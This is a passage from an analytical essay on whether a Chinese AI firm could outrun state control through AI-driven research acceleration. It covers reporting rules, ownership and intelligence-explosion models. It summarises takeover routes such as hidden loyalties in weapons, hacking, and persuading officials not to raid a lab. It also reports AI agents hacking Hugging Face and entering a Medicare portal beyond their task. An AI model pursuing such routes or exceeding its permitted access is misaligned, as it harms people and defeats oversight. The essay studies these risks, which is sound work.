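# Whether a Chinese AI firm could gain a decisive lead before the party-state reacted

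## The question, the Chinese state and its AI firms

Several private companies in China build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. They operate under the Chinese Communist Party, which directs the government, the courts, the police and the army. The term "party-state" refers to all of these as a single system. The party-state has a great deal of leverage over firms because it can use, or threaten to use, its powers over their people, money, licences, computers and premises. Police can detain a founder within a day, for example. But these powers protect the state only if officials use them in time. If a company's AI began to improve very quickly, the company might in principle reach a point where the government could no longer stop it, and officials might learn of the danger only afterwards.

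A firm would have a "decisive lead" if its AI advantage were large enough that it could defy its own government and the government could not stop it. A lead over rival firms is a much smaller advantage, since the police can still compel the maker of the world's best chatbot to obey. In the usual account, a firm might turn a lead over rivals into a decisive one by using AI to do AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. Researchers disagree widely about how fast that could go.

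There is no public evidence that any Chinese AI firm is trying to defy the state, and the behaviour on record suggests cooperation. DeepSeek, the best known of these firms, has spent the past year helping Huawei and other domestic chipmakers run powerful models on their hardware, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026. The question is what a firm could do, and no contest of this kind has happened anywhere, so an answer has to draw on models of AI progress, dated cases of Beijing acting against companies, and theory. Registry filings, official texts and press reports provide better evidence of who owns the firms and who can give them orders.

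### The timing test

The state acts in time if

**detection delay + decision delay + execution delay < time to a decisive lead**

with every quantity counted in calendar time from the moment the firm's progress speeds up. The left-hand side is the state's reaction time.

A kitchen fire has the same parts. The clock starts when the pan catches fire. The detection delay lasts until someone who can call the fire brigade smells the smoke and realises there is a fire. For the state, it lasts until officials with the power to act know of the capability and believe that it matters. The decision delay runs from then until the dispatcher sends an engine, or until officials issue an order. The execution delay follows, and lasts until the crew has the flames under control, or until the state has effective control of the firm's systems. The time to a decisive lead corresponds to the time the fire takes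 to spread beyond what the crew could put out.

Suppose, hypothetically, that officials take five months to find out what a firm is doing, three weeks to decide how to respond and one week to carry out the order, or about six months in all. They could stop a firm that needs nine months to gain a decisive lead with three months to spare, but a firm that needs only four would succeed before they found out. Carrying out the order faster would not help in the second case, because that step takes only one week of the six months.

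The one-day arrest therefore does little to settle whether the party-state would react in time. Detaining a founder is only part of the execution delay, and the model may still be running afterward on machines whose passwords are held by engineers who are still at work. The detection delay can also continue after the state has the facts, if an inspector reads a lab's results and dismisses them.

The test simplifies in at least one way, by treating a decisive lead as a single moment. A firm's ability to resist would presumably grow gradually, and seizing the firm would become harder and riskier before it became impossible. Controls set up beforehand, such as officials stationed inside the company, shorten the delays on the left side of the test.

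### Who can give a firm orders

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, the committee of senior officials he leads, are at the top of the party-state. They can order any other body to act and settle any argument between ministries, and no Chinese court will overrule them. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that steers research policy, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. But these few people have a whole country to run, and news of one laboratory's results has to pass through many levels of officials to reach them.

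The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that AI firms deal with most often. It first managed online content, then took on cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. Companies file their public generative AI services with the CAC (238 services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023), and its specialised teams audit whether models answer politically sensitive questions acceptably. This oversight gives the CAC real power over what a firm may offer the public, but it is much weaker evidence that the CAC would recognise a jump in a model's ability to do research.

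The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, tends to favour growth. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and Chinese officials read signature order as a measure of influence. It has also promoted assessing how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of sensitive technology, which gives it power over a firm that wants to sell its technology or move its research abroad, but little over an experiment running inside China.

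The security services are responsible for using physical force. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who under the Criminal Procedure Law can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must approve an arrest. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and state secrets. The Party's anti-corruption investigators can detain a person for months without a lawyer. These bodies can act within hours of an order, but unless they have informants in the laboratory, they are probably not the first to understand a training result.

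Provincial and city governments are closest to the firms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. So local officials already pay close attention to at least one developer. They also use subsidies and research parks to compete with other provinces for AI companies, and an official who has backed a local firm has a reason to report its successes to superiors faster than its dangers.

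With this many bodies involved, it matters which one would be responsible for responding. The Carnegie Endowment divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. It named the leading agency or agencies for each of the first three, but put "TBD" for the fourth, which began in early 2025. If there is still no settled lead, a warning could reach several ministries before any of them felt obliged to act, which would lengthen the decision delay.

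### The firms and their owners

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as the leading American ones. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department. The other two leading developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, are much larger companies. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.

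The best public account of who owns the start-ups is *Built and Owned* (2026) by WireScreen, a firm that maps Chinese corporate records. It traces each shareholder to its ultimate owners as of 6 August 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of its Chinese company. A national AI fund held 0.28%, the only outside stake with a vote under the reported terms of a June financing round. The fund had at one point planned to lead that round, Mint reported, but invested about $150 million of the more than $7.4 billion total. Most other investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and agreed to leave it there for five years.

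WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot, a Beijing company. None of them is among its thirteen direct shareholders, so WireScreen identified them by tracing the funds and partnerships that are. Their stakes range from 7.4% for the national social security fund to 0.1% for a district office. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%. At Zhipu, which floated in Hong Kong in January 2026, eight shareholders acting together control 30.2%, government bodies hold 4.9% and Tsinghua University holds 3.5%. WireScreen did not break down the ownership of Alibaba or ByteDance, which it treats as incumbents. Alibaba and Tencent are both investors in the start-ups.

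The DeepSeek figure is already out of date. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the company was closing a second round of about 100 billion yuan, with the battery maker CATL and Tencent among the biggest investors. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that registry records showed two state-owned telecoms carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the new backers. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts the state's share of the new money at 27%. I am wary of that number because the same passage includes in the second round a $150 million contribution that Mint had reported in June. Liang's share has presumably fallen, and the state's has risen from almost nothing.

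I think ownership matters less for the timing test than one might expect from the percentages. The police do not need a shareholding to detain anyone, and they can reach the Chinese operating company, where the staff and licences sit, whoever owns it. Shares matter mainly as a source of information. An investor with a vote and a contact in the company might hear early that something had changed, while a pension fund several layers up a chain of partnerships almost certainly would not. Founder control gives officials one person to put pressure on, but it also lets that person decide, with few others involved, what officials get to hear.

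### How seriously Beijing takes general AI

The detection delay ends only when officials believe that a capability matters, so its length depends on what they expect from AI. Americans in the field usually use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean systems that match or beat people at nearly all mental work. Chinese official texts use the phrase 通用人工智能, "general artificial intelligence", and much of the dispute is over whether this means the same thing.

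In *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026), Kyle Chan argues that Beijing cares mainly about AI's economic uses. The 2017 national AI plan uses the term "AGI" once, in passing. The "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services, does not directly mention AGI, and Xi did not mention it at the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI. Where officials do use the term, Chan thinks they mean something like "general-purpose AI", as opposed to tools built for one task. He cites a 2023 *People's Daily* article that draws this contrast. However, the passage he quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI" that makes inferences in a human-like way, which does not fit his reading well.

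Chan's better evidence is how Beijing has behaved. A government racing to AGI would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, taken over the data centres of companies like Alibaba, and stopped its laboratories from giving away their best models. As of February, Beijing had done none of these things. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers see AI much as they see electricity or the internet, as hugely important but not a break in history or a source of lasting advantage for the first country to get there.

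The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion, partly from the same documents. It treats the line in the 2017 plan as the start of a policy that has since strengthened. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city issued measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. On this reading, wide deployment and frontier research are parts of a single strategy, so evidence that China is pursuing deployment does not suggest that it is neglecting frontier research.

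Chan attributes some of this to translation, and reads several of the local programmes as ordinary AI policy under a grander name. But he accepts that the Beijing institute is explicitly pursuing AGI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, a month after his essay, offered some evidence for each side. It commits to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the reference is less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, and the newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* interpreted its brevity as a sign that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term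 applications. Party and cabinet guidelines in October 2026 were similarly mixed. They called for breakthroughs in AI theory and for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, and told officials to put the real economy first, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*.

I think the Jamestown Foundation is closer to right about the party-state's priorities, and Chan about its expectations. General AI is now part of national planning. But a programme with milestones out to 2035 suggests that officials expect steady progress, and none of the official texts that either source cites shows them expecting a single laboratory to leap ahead within months.

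The people who run China's AI laboratories sometimes talk about AI that improves itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that AI will go past AGI to a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a "closed loop" in which a system acts, learns from the result and modifies its own model. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI more modestly, as "smart enough to do human work". Still, the idea of a sudden acceleration seems more familiar inside the firms than among the officials who would have to react to one.

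If Chan is right, ministers would probably read a report that a laboratory had tripled its pace as good economic news, and the detection delay would continue. If the Jamestown Foundation is right, more officials are watching the frontier and would understand what they saw. But they would also have more reason to let a national champion keep going, particularly if they thought the United States was ahead, so slower decisions could use up some of the time saved by noticing earlier. The Carnegie Endowment found that Beijing has tended to loosen control over technology firms when it felt behind and tighten it when it felt strong. If that pattern held, a real breakthrough would bring tighter control, but only once the leadership had recognised it as one.

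## How soon a firm could get beyond the state's reach

If ministers mistook a firm's sudden progress for good economic news, the seriousness of the mistake would depend on how fast the firm was moving. Officials would have time to change their minds if the firm needed two years to gain a decisive lead, but probably not if it needed two months. No company has ever held such a lead, so estimates of how large it would have to be rest on theory. Estimates of speed can draw on models of AI progress, which researchers have fitted to roughly a decade of data, most of it from American and British laboratories.

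### What the firm would have to overcome

Such a lead is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Bostrom argued that whether one project could get that far ahead depended largely on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the front-runner would probably finish before anyone else had begun, but if it took decades, many projects would go through it at the same time.

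A firm facing its own government needs less than this, since it does not have to dominate the world, or even China. But it starts from a much worse position than a foreign rival would. Its researchers live in Chinese cities with their families, and its chips sit in data centres whose addresses officials can look up. State-owned companies supply its electricity, so officials could have the power cut without understanding the model.

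A lead is decisive only if the firm could keep it after the police entered its offices. Copies of its systems might already be running on machines that the police could not find. The firm might threaten damage that the leadership would not accept, such as damage to the banks, or it might disable the forces sent against it. It might also influence senior officials so effectively that nobody ordered a raid.

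In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine which AI capabilities could make a coup possible. They intend their account of the danger to apply to autocracies as well as democracies. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, weapons research, strategic planning and persuasion. The number of copies matters too. They estimate that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion of them by 2030, all working around the clock. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

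The report describes four ways to seize power with military AI. In three of them, the armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, and the plotter exploits a badly designed chain of command, builds a hidden loyalty into the weapons or hacks them. A Chinese AI firm could try these only if the army depended on machines that the firm had helped design or could break into. The fourth is to build a private force quickly and in secret. In the report's example, a company automates its own research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials.

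That scenario fits China badly. In most of it, the government looks on while a company acquires an industrial base. A Chinese company would need land, permits and power from local officials at every step. Hacking and persuasion look more useful to such a firm, since they need no factories. AI systems can already break into real companies. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each meant to be working on cyber tests in isolation coordinated with one another and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*; this is Alan Chan, not the Kyle Chan who wrote about Beijing's view of AGI). But paralysing a state would be much harder than hacking one company, and a firm that brought down the power grid might also bring down its own data centres.

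Davidson and colleagues also explain how one project might get far ahead of the rest. Rising costs would drive out competitors, or a government might merge several projects into one. The first project to automate AI research could then advance much faster than the others and prolong its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A Chinese firm would need official help for some of this. A merger ordered by Beijing, for example, would presumably put the combined project under closer state control.

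### Why capability might not become power

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control of the Soviet Union, which had a huge army and soon had its own bomb. A firm with the world's best AI would start with far less than the United States had, because it would have no army, no territory and no allies that had either.

Chan and colleagues, who are mostly worried about rapid AI progress, accept several points of this kind. Even AI that outperformed people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments and set up supply chains for specialised materials. A weapon design is useless until the weapon has been built and tested. AI capabilities may also spread to other companies and governments fast enough to preserve the existing checks on power. In some fields, better AI could help the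 defender more than the attacker.

Progress could also be uneven. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can check a proof or the speed of a piece of code much more quickly than it can check whether a political strategy works. A firm might therefore be years ahead at making AI training more efficient and still be no better than its rivals at predicting what the Politburo will do.

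These objections are strongest against the private army. They are weaker against hacking, because the attacker can test its tools on computers. It is unclear how far they apply to persuasion, since no one has tried using superhuman AI to talk a security service out of raiding a laboratory. Perhaps no lead in software alone would be enough. The firm would then also need time to acquire factories, forces or allies before its lead became decisive, and the state would be considerably safer than estimates of software progress suggest.

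### How AI could speed up its own development

If a developer's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers to look for the next improvement. But improvements tend to become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Researchers express this balance as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. It continues at a steady pace if r is 1 and fades if r is below 1.

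Chan and colleagues derive the condition from an equation that economists use for innovation in general. If A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour, then

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better automated researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

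The values come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the starting pace would take about five weeks.

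This calculation assumes that AI does all AI research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, where progress would not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers. Developers were also adding chips rapidly during the period studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

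Forethought's researchers had reached a similar view earlier. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even if the developer got no more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, using a model that combines the initial speed-up from AI taking over the research, the value of r, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

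One author later conceded, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, that it was fair to call the limits far more uncertain than the model allowed. A wider range for those limits would put more probability on very dramatic accelerations. The agreement between these sources is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Davidson is an author of all three and Eth of two.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's systems are already useful enough to keep such a loop going. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much AI capability rises with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with greater capability. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, so sustaining the loop requires research effort to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on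 the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score.

There is almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, but the authors make a rough estimate. Engineers at the American developer Anthropic reported in 2026 that its AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, so the reported gain comes to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points, and the authors think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

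They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 26% of the company's research and development largely on its own in August 2026, up from 1% in March. An average over a year and a half could easily miss a recent change of that size.

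Some research tasks may take longer to automate than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI on research. The developer gets more automated research from the same chips, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The model treats research tasks as complements, so more automated labour has limited benefit while people still have to do an essential part of the job, such as deciding which experiments are worthwhile.

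### Whether chips would set the pace

The most important objection to a rapid acceleration is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Automated researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips if they can choose experiments better and learn more from small ones, but most of them will be waiting for chips if they have to test every idea on a model close to the size of the best ones.

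Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. To estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between computing and staff, they looked at how each company changed its mix of the two as the price of computing fell relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely replace computing, and an explosion is possible. If it is below 1, an explosion could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

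Their estimate of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can readily replace chips. When they counted the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which suggests that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

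The data are too weak to choose between these. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and DeepSeek's cover just 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. But a later estimate from Epoch AI, an American research institute, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If developers choose to use that much of their computing for experiments, experiments are probably hard to replace, though better researchers might still get more from each one.

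Even good ideas may require more chips before they improve a company's models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements to AI algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a company that invented better algorithms but could not add computing power would see its models improve for a while and then stop improving.

Time is also a constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson found possible ways around both slow training and expensive experiments. For example, developers can keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues list the same workaround, but say it is unclear how much developers can improve a model this way.

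### What is different about a Chinese firm

If access to chips determines how fast AI firms progress, a Chinese firm should progress more slowly than an American one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek has since raised much more money, but that does not remove the limit on chips.

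Despite the shortage, a firm would probably have enough automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers once AI reached expert level, give or take a factor of ten. By the same method, a hypothetical Chinese firm with a twentieth as much computing would have about a million, or a hundred thousand at the low end. The leading AI companies now employ only thousands. But the firm would lack the computing to test its automated researchers' ideas. Such experiments matter to Chinese companies too, since a 2026 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that these companies' final training runs, like OpenAI's, use only a small part of their research and development computing.

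Chinese developers have shown that they can train capable models with few chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes a main training run of under two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, a small number by American standards. This is good evidence that DeepSeek can make software efficient, the skill that gives a firm an advantage in the feedback loop. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could get far ahead of its competitors, because a company following others already knows roughly what is possible.

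*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, by improving software, improving chip technology and expanding chip production. The two hardware loops depend on factories and equipment, and usually take years. In China they would also involve companies such as Huawei and the local governments that approve new plants, which would make them hard to keep quiet. A firm hoping to get beyond the state's reach before officials reacted would therefore have to rely mostly on software.

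None of the five leading Chinese developers has a long lead over the rest, which also makes it harder for one firm to get beyond the state's reach. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best openly released models were four months behind the best closed ones. Open release helps competitors catch up, and it lets the state use a capable model without seizing one. A firm that began to accelerate could stop releasing its best models and keep them for use inside the company.

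Chinese laboratories are also working on the methods that a software loop would need. DeepSeek's R1 improved by attempting problems and learning from which attempts succeeded, and Chan and colleagues use it as an example of how AI can get past a shortage of human data. But the measurements of how much AI now contributes to AI research come from American companies and may not hold for laboratories with fewer chips. A Chinese firm could be further from a self-sustaining loop than Anthropic, or nearer than outsiders think.

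### Working out the time

A simple formula turns these ideas into a number of months. The speed-up factor, s, is how many months of progress, at the earlier normal rate, a developer makes in one calendar month. Let L be the firm's initial lead over its rivals, and D the lead it needs, both in months of normal progress. If rivals continue at the normal rate, the firm gains s − 1 months on them every month, so that

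**time to a decisive lead = (D − L) / (s − 1)**

The state can use rivals' AI to defend itself, so D is best thought of as the gap the firm would need over the best AI available to the government. If D is 24 months and L is 2, the firm needs 22 months to open that gap at twice its normal speed, 5.5 months at five times and 2 months at twelve times.

The figure of 24 is an assumption. To give a sense of what it means, AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic went from a few per cent to over 80% in 16 months, between January 2025 and May 2026. A gap of two years could be very large in hacking and might make no difference to whether the police can get through a door. The result is sensitive to the choice:

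| Speed-up factor | Months needed if D = 12 | Months needed if D = 24 | Months needed if D = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 46 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 2 | 4.2 |

*Months needed to gain a lead of D, starting two months ahead of rivals who continue at normal speed.*

Davidson and Houlden's estimates can be put into the same formula. Three years of progress in one year is an average speed-up factor of 3, which gives 11 months when D is 24. Ten years of progress in one year is a factor of 10, which gives about two and a half months. But those estimates assume that AI has already taken over AI research, and they do not account for China's chip shortage. The shortest times in the table also look doubtful because a single large training run can take more than two months. A firm could gain a two-year lead in two months only by repeatedly improving models it already had.

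Rivals would probably speed up too. If they move at q times normal speed, the denominator becomes s − q. A firm moving at five times normal speed would need 11 months to gain a decisive lead over rivals moving at three times normal speed, and 22 months if they moved at four times. If they matched its speed, its lead would stay at two months of normal progress and never become decisive.

More realistically, rivals may also speed up once their own AI reaches the level at which the leader's progress took off. A rival two months behind would reach that level two months later and then progress as fast as the leader. The leader's advantage would stop growing at 2 × s months of normal progress, where s is the speed-up factor. With a factor of 5, that is only 10 months. To reach 24 months, the firm would need a factor of at least 12, or it would have to keep its rivals from following, for instance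 by hiding its methods or buying up their chips. With a one-month head start, it would need a factor of 24.

The formula also treats the speed-up as constant, but in the model Chan and colleagues use, it builds up gradually. On their central figures, a firm that started two months ahead would need about 17 months to get 24 months ahead if rivals continued at the normal rate. The firm would be only about three and a half months ahead after eight and a half months, and less than seven months ahead after a year. It would gain more than ten months of its lead in the final two months.

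## When officials would notice a jump in capability

For most of those 17 months, officials looking at the firm's public products would see little unusual. They would need information from inside the firm to learn of the change sooner.

Chinese regulations are fairly clear about what a firm must report. Much less is known about what firms tell officials in private, because the only public evidence is a few accounts by journalists and visitors.

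### Inside the firm

A few researchers would probably notice first, when their experiments started to succeed more often. They might take weeks to trust the results, because a high test score can mean that the questions leaked into the training data, and a faster pace of research becomes clear only over several projects. The researchers would tell their managers and perhaps the founder, but at this stage nobody would have to tell the government.

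The firm might then use the model for the firm's own AI research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define "internal deployment" as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the firm if used internally than if sold. Keeping the model internal also stops competitors from using it.

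OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept its voice generator, Voice Engine, inside the company for over a year. Both examples are American, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish very little about how they use unreleased systems. Stix and colleagues also suspect that developers test internal systems less thoroughly than public ones and discover some of their abilities only by using them. If so, a Chinese firm might itself be slow to recognize a jump in capability.

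Chinese developers currently have a financial reason to release models quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast transcript from July 2026, staff writer Aqib Zakaria points out that they want to earn money from each model before they have to release the next, and that a company short of cash loses money with every week of delay. That makes long internal use unlikely for an ordinary model. It is more plausible for a model that could speed up the firm's research, especially if the firm had just raised several billion dollars.

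### What the firm would have to report

The CAC's filing system covers generative AI that firms offer to the public. Article 2 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* exempts companies and research institutions that develop and use the technology without providing services to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) also concluded that the rules exclude research and internal applications. A firm with a public chatbot would have to file the chatbot, but these rules would not require it to disclose a better model that it kept in-house.

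Filing would also reveal only part of what a public model could do, because the checks concentrate on content. ChinaTalk's July 2026 article *China's Mythos Moment* found no sign that the government monitors releases for abilities in hacking or biology. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark, but in response to problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The checks and the benchmark would not necessarily reveal that a model could do a year's research in a month.

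Since 16 October 2026, firms have also had to register certain transfers of technology abroad with the Ministry of Commerce. The ministry's draft controls apply to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or rank in the world's top ten on some public measure, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The system can work quickly, as DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cited an account linked to state television.

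Firms have to register only when they sell or license technology abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. A firm that kept its model at home would have nothing to register, and the model would not appear in a public ranking if nobody outside the firm had tested it. The registration form covers the recipient and the intended use, so officials would learn little from it about whether the model could do AI research.

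China's fastest reporting rules deal with cyber incidents. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (China Law Library translation), in force since 1 November 2025, require most network operators to report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of learning of it. That office then has one hour to report the most serious cases to the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Operators of critical infrastructure must make their first report within one hour. The CAC could therefore learn of a major data leak within five hours of the company discovering it.

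An incident, however, means harm to networks, information systems or data. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) gives the thresholds for mandatory reporting, which include exposing the personal information of more than a million people and causing direct losses of over 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The firm must describe the systems involved, the damage, the likely cause and its response. A laboratory whose model had just tripled the speed of its research would have suffered no harm, so it would have no incident to report.

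An incident could still expose a capability by accident if a model damaged someone else's systems, but the reporting deadline starts only when someone notices the incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A rule like China's might have cut the 10 to 40 days between OpenAI's discovery and its report to a few hours, but it would not have helped OpenAI find out sooner.

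The Medicare case also had a date and an affected computer that investigators could examine. A rise in the pace of research has neither, so there may be no day when a firm clearly should have reported it.

### What regulators might hear informally

Officials may learn a good deal that firms aren't required to report on any form. According to ChinaTalk, developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and would probably mention a dangerous ability before releasing a model, because a firm that released one too hastily could face a crackdown. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, thinks the CAC probably knows what models can do before they come out. Zakaria is more sceptical. He thinks the state would know that Moonshot's next model was exceptional only if Moonshot said so and officials believed it.

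Outsiders have little evidence about how soon officials would notice a jump in capability. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a writer's visits to about ten Chinese AI and robotics companies in May 2026. In one late-night conversation, the writer heard that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was being fairly hands-off. The laboratories depended on the CAC for permits, but they seemed to assume they should do as much as possible until an official told them to stop. Huang and Li reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that by July officials were consulting laboratories about how to protect valuable technology and considering stricter reviews before release. The CAC and other agencies therefore probably hear more from laboratories now than they did in the spring.

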